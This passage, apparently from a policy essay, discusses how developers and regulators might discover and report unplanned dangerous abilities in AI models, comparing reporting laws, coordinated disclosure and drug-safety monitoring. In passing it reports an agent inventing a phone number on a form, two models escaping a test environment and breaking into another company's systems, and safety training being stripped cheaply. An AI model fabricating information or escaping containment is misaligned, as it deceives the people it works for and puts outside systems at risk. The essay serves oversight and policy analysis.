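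The record also showed two behaviors the researchers had not set out to measure. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. Later, while waiting for Apple's decision, it began handing routine checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes. Its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3, although nobody had told it to save money. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would not have revealed either behavior.

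The run cost roughly $1,000 and the setup took about eight hours of people's time, which is little for one task but a lot for hundreds. A single success also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the records of longer tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss things. They noticed the invented phone number only when they went through the record afterwards. Somebody also still has to choose the task, and watching an agent build a breathing-exercise app is unlikely to reveal what it knows about electricity.

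### Using AI to search for abilities

AI can propose far more tasks than people can. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had one model invent tasks for another, or for itself, and look for surprising successes and failures. They used the method across models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and grouped the thousands of different tasks it produced into dozens of broader areas. People who checked the automatic marking mostly agreed with it.

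This is the most direct attempt at the problem, because no person has to think of the ability first. But the searching model has to propose it instead, and may miss the same things as the text it was trained on. It may also be unable to judge answers beyond its own ability. For example, it could accept a plan for a blackout that would fail on a real grid, or reject as nonsense one that would work.

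Checking false alarms could account for much of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tests a model on 20,000 tasks and ten of them reveal a dangerous new ability. If the automatic marker flags all ten, along with 2% of the rest, human experts will have about 410 results to check, and only one in 41 will show a dangerous ability. A large company can manage that, but less easily if each check needs an electrical engineer and a good simulator.

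Developers already use AI to search for bad behaviour. OpenAI has an automated attacker that looks for ways around its models' safeguards, and Anthropic runs automated audits of how its models behave. Both companies could adapt these tools to look for new skills, though new skills are harder to recognise than broken rules.

### Letting more outsiders in

Outside testers bring different knowledge, but their access is often limited. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between testers who can only send prompts and read the answers, those who can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal workings, and those with full access to its internals. They argue that testers with deeper access can find abilities that prompting alone misses.

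Evaluators are often short of time as well. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. AISI couldn't finish part of its work on Astra and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Outside testers have found signs of new capabilities even when nobody knew what to look for. SecureBio tested Astra before release and found that it was the first model they had seen produce designable proteins within the time and computing allowed. This was a better hint of what OpenAI would report in November than OpenAI's own result of 0% on the binding test.

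Wider access gives more people the chance to leak trade secrets or learn how to get around safeguards, and the company's staff have to set up and supervise the work. A longer test may also delay a release, or its results may apply to a version the company has since changed. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled connections, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, as other industries do.

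Giving the same kinds of testers more access would do little to reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. SecureBio looks for biological dangers, and METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was about automated AI research. With another month, each would probably have learned more about its own subject. Information about training may help more. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outsiders with the deepest level of access should be able to search the training data. Those outsiders might notice that the coding model had practised on many simulations of power systems, which would give them a reason to ask what it had learned from them.

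### Whether a list of the worst harms is enough

Overseers arguably don't need to know everything a model can do. A model may have thousands of unplanned skills, and most, like translating French, will never hurt anyone. If testers check thoroughly for the few abilities that could kill large numbers of people, they can leave users to discover the rest.

There are good reasons to test models on a fixed list of fields. Testing is expensive, and the list lets experts build good tests and compare models over time, as they did with Mythos Preview's hacking. Severe harm in an unlisted field would also probably require general skills, such as long-term planning, that developers already measure.

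The reply works only if the list is nearly complete, and nobody can check whether it is. People write these lists from what people have done or imagined, but a model learns from a different mixture of material. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts would miss. The blackout plan is a simpler example, in which the kind of harm was obvious but the method was not on the list.

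Overseers could partly address this by listing harms instead of methods. They might give a varied group of experts a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and ask them to look for any way of killing more than 50 people that involves neither the listed weapons nor hacking. This search would be much smaller than one for every new ability, and an electrical engineer in the group could plausibly find the blackout plan. The findings would still depend on which experts took part, and the company would have to guard them carefully.

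A list is therefore a good way to decide what to test most, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Google's tests don't fully support its rule that a model below every listed level poses an acceptable risk. Google says it also keeps looking for new areas of danger and learns from monitoring its models after release. Those efforts matter most for an ability like the blackout plan, because a model with that ability would have passed the listed tests.

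## Finding and reporting unplanned abilities during use

If the coding model passes every test before release, the company will learn of its blackout ability only when somebody comes across it while using the model. An employee might find it within days, or a customer a year later. The longer it takes, the more people will have the model and the less the company can undo.

### While only the staff have it

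Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that Anthropic did not plan to release.

Employees use a new model all day and can look up exactly what it did, so they are well placed to notice something odd. But most work on software and might never ask the model about electrical loads. An engineer who found the blackout plan would presumably tell a manager, but no American frontier AI law would require the company to tell anyone else. SB 53 protects some safety staff who go to the authorities, but mainly when the danger is a catastrophic risk listed in the law.

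California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives would create a similar federal duty. Mythos Preview went from internal use to public announcement in about six weeks, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive too late.

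In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform company, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act cite an incident of this kind as one that no federal agency could see coming. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves and require its pre-release tests to cover that ability. CAISI could also ask developers with federal testing agreements for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

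Those figures could reveal a sudden jump in a model the public has never seen. However, the bill focuses on one ability that people already worry about. If the coding model were no better than its predecessor at AI research, its figures would look normal.

Another precaution is to delay using a much more capable model to improve future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required wait for developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

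If developers don't wait before using a new model, it could be writing code or training data for its successor before anyone knows much about what it can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and they don't estimate how much anyone would discover during the wait.

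A waiting period could even slow discovery, unless the company lets people from other fields try the new model in the meantime. The wait keeps some of the people most likely to test the model's limits from using it in their main work.

### When the law wants to hear about harm

Suppose nobody at the developer notices, and six months after release a customer who works for an electricity company finds the blackout plan. The customer has no legal duty to tell anyone. Even if the customer tells the developer, most reporting rules won't apply, because they only cover events that have already happened.

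Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. For example, they have 10 days to report a death.

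California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a listed catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. FRONTIER would shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours and remove the requirement that the first two kinds cause death or injury. Developers would then have to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, but still only after a thief or a model had done something.

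If an attacker followed the model's plan for the blackout and 60 people died, neither California's law nor FRONTIER would clearly require the developer to report it, because the plan falls outside their lists of catastrophic risks.

The public can also file reports under both California's law and FRONTIER. But under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The customer who found the plan would be a member of the public, and would also have no incident to report.

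Voluntary records have the same limitation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harm from systems in use. The database doesn't track near misses or foreseeable risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) sees SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and warns that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

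### Reporting an ability before anyone uses it

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI "incident", in which harm has occurred, from a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. A dangerous ability that nobody has misused is a hazard. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a US hub that would accept reports of both.

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill on 25 June 2026 that would require developers to report some hazards, as PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give a developer seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce once it knows, or reasonably believes, that a covered model has one of several dangerous abilities, including those that could materially help with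 serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary would have to require a faster report and tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving it. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

If the bill had been law in February and the Secretary had designated the model, Anthropic would probably have had to report Mythos Preview's hacking ability weeks before announcing it. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm.

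A third reportable ability is speeding up or automating AI research, but only if the model has shown it "when unprompted". Developers normally discover this ability by asking a model to do such work, so the bill, read literally, might exclude the most common kind of evidence.

This bill would not cover the blackout plan either, since the plan is hard to call a cyber operation and involves none of the listed weapons. The Secretary could add other abilities, but only by making a rule, which would take months and require somebody to have thought of the ability. The first report of blackout planning would therefore have to be voluntary.

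To encourage honesty, the bill would stop governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except over the reporting duty itself. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer. But the bill would let agencies use a report to prevent a risk to the public. If the Secretary ordered the developer to suspend the model after reading a report, a court might have to decide whether the order counted as preventing a risk or regulating the developer.

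| Rule | Usual deadline | Must the developer report the blackout plan before any harm? | Must it report a deadly blackout that followed the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days for signatories, depending on the harm | Perhaps, in an updated risk report | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No | Probably not |
| FRONTIER, July text | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
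| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Only if the Secretary has added it by rule | Only if the Secretary has added it by rule |

The "perhaps" for the EU comes from a less noticed part of the Code. Signatories must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe that their case for calling the model's risks acceptable no longer holds. A developer that learned its model could black out a region would struggle to argue that its case still held. This duty depends on the developer's own judgement, but it applies even if no harm has occurred and the danger isn't on a list.

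### Telling the people who can fix it

A report to a regulator doesn't by itself protect an electricity grid. Software companies already handle a similar problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker repairs it, and the finder publishes the details later.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapt this to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. In ordinary disclosure, the company that hears about the flaw can usually fix it, but the developer of the coding model can't repair a power grid. They therefore propose putting a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, between the "finders" of an ability and the "defenders" who can prepare for it.

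The customer would report the blackout plan to the coordinator, directly or through the developer. The coordinator would check whether the report deserved attention and send it to a working group led by an agency, which for electricity might be the Department of Energy. Grid operators could then try the plan in their own simulators and change how their equipment responds to sudden swings in demand. No one would publish the details until the operators had done this.

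O'Brien and colleagues found several obstacles to reporting. People who find dangerous abilities have reasons to keep quiet, and no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer dangers, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Vagueness can lead nervous companies to report everything, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or to report too little because they aren't sure they are legally protected.

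The proposal takes its definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covers any "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health and safety, and lists weapons, hacking and evasion of human control only as examples. The blackout plan would qualify, so this broad and rather vague wording works better here than the precise lists in the newer bills. Vagueness is also less harmful in a scheme for sharing warnings than in a law that imposes fines.

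Kolt and colleagues would add an incentive for companies to take part. Only developers that share information about risks and safeguards would receive such information from others.

The cryptography discoveries of 2026 followed a similar course. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says Anthropic showed its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. The group published its assessment two weeks later, on the day the results came out, so the public learned of the attack and its limits at the same time.

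Anthropic (2026) then published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, before the companies described their part, the government publicly urged a faster move to newer systems.

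This went very well, but the circumstances were unusually good. The companies were deliberately testing their models' cryptographic skills, they recognised what they had found, and replacement systems already existed. Biology is less prepared. According to an article in War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, while the channels for information about cyberattacks are more developed.

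Governments may also misuse what they learn. The German army, for example, wanted tabun as a weapon after learning of it. A coordinator would gradually collect descriptions of ways to cause great harm, and would need to protect them from foreign spies and from people in its own government who carry out attacks.

### What drug safety monitoring can teach

Drug regulators have collected reports of unexpected effects for decades because trials are too small to find the rare ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will develop liver failure from it.

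Doctors, patients and companies report suspected drug side effects to regulators. But when Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006, they found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

Six can still be enough, because regulators compare proportions instead of counting cases. If six of the drug's 300 reports (2%) mention liver failure, but only 0.4% of reports for other drugs do, the ratio is 5. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a reason to investigate if it is supported by at least three cases and a statistical test. Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it is equally common for all side effects. But the ratio will be misleading if, for example, news stories prompt doctors to report one effect more than others.

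The cholesterol drug cerivastatin shows that this system can work, but slowly. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001, four years after its approval in the United States. By then, the FDA had received reports of 31 US deaths from severe muscle breakdown.

Drug companies must also report to the FDA within 15 days any serious reaction that is "unexpected", meaning that the drug's label doesn't list it. This is almost the reverse of the AI laws, which mostly cover dangers that somebody has already listed. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report any seriously dangerous ability that the model's published safety document doesn't mention. It would apply to the blackout plan as soon as the developer knew about it, and would give developers a reason to write thorough safety documents.

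The comparison is weaker for noticing a problem, because a dangerous ability causes no symptoms. A user who finds one may think it is merely clever, and someone who plans to use it will keep quiet. The method of comparing proportions also depends on counting reports in a category, and no category exists yet for a new ability.

Developers of hosted models have a big advantage over drug regulators because they can often see how people use the product. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts and warned the targets. Developers can also use software to group conversations by topic, as Anthropic does with a system called Clio, and check the groups for new subjects that nobody thought to search for. Privacy limits this kind of monitoring,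 and some business customers pay for arrangements under which the developer keeps no records.

### Abilities that arrive after the review

Results from a pre-release test may be accurate at the time but describe the model poorly a year later, because people keep finding ways to get the model to do more.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and estimated how much extra training compute would have raised benchmark scores as much as each one did. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

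On that measure, a fivefold improvement makes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is above the threshold in California's law, but the law would still count only the first. The comparison holds only for benchmarks that the improvement helps with, so the improved model doesn't necessarily gain every ability of a model trained with more operations.

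Giving a model more attempts can also have a large effect. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems in one attempt, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. Extra attempts help most where a computer can check the answers, as it can with many software attacks. They would help less with the blackout plan unless the attacker had a good simulator of the grid.

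Goemans and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They worry that extra computing lets people bring openly available models closer to the level of restricted ones. The Chinese group's 2025 attack also depended on a complicated system the attackers had built around Claude Code, and Anthropic could hardly have tested that system before release.

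The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by listing new tools and increased computing during use as examples of changes that can require a developer to update its risk report. But the developer has to know about the change, and a customer who builds better tools has no reason to share them with the developer. Developers could partly make up for this by retesting their released models every few months with the best public tools. Goemans and colleagues also expect that future models may keep learning while people use them, in which case the model itself would differ from the one that was reviewed.

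### Switching a model off

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers or those of a few cloud companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic shut both off for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amazon's cloud service said the same night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for every user in every region, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

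The suspension lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the letter that ended it to 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but that doing so also cuts off harmless uses. Every customer lost the models, including any who were using them to repair their own software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published its order, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it.

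The developer could respond more narrowly to the blackout plan by refusing requests about switching large loads, though this would annoy honest grid engineers. It could also search its records for anyone who had already made such requests.

None of this works for a model that people have downloaded. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* uses this leak to argue that a dangerous model can spread even if its developer never meant to release it. It also says that removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200. A developer can stop offering the file and ask websites to delete it, but can't control the copies on other people's computers or see how people use them.

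Many people also build on downloadable models. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Any of them might add a tool that brings out a new ability. But outsiders can also study a downloadable model as closely as they like, and they may find a danger that the developer missed and warn people about it, although nobody can withdraw the model.

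A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could therefore host the model for several months first, so that early reports arrive while it can still act on them. This would delay the benefits of open release, and it wouldn't catch abilities that depend on tools nobody has built yet. If somebody found the blackout plan after the weights were public, the remaining defence would be to change the grid, for example by limiting how quickly large loads can switch on and off. Grid operators could do that only if whoever found the plan told them before an attacker used it.
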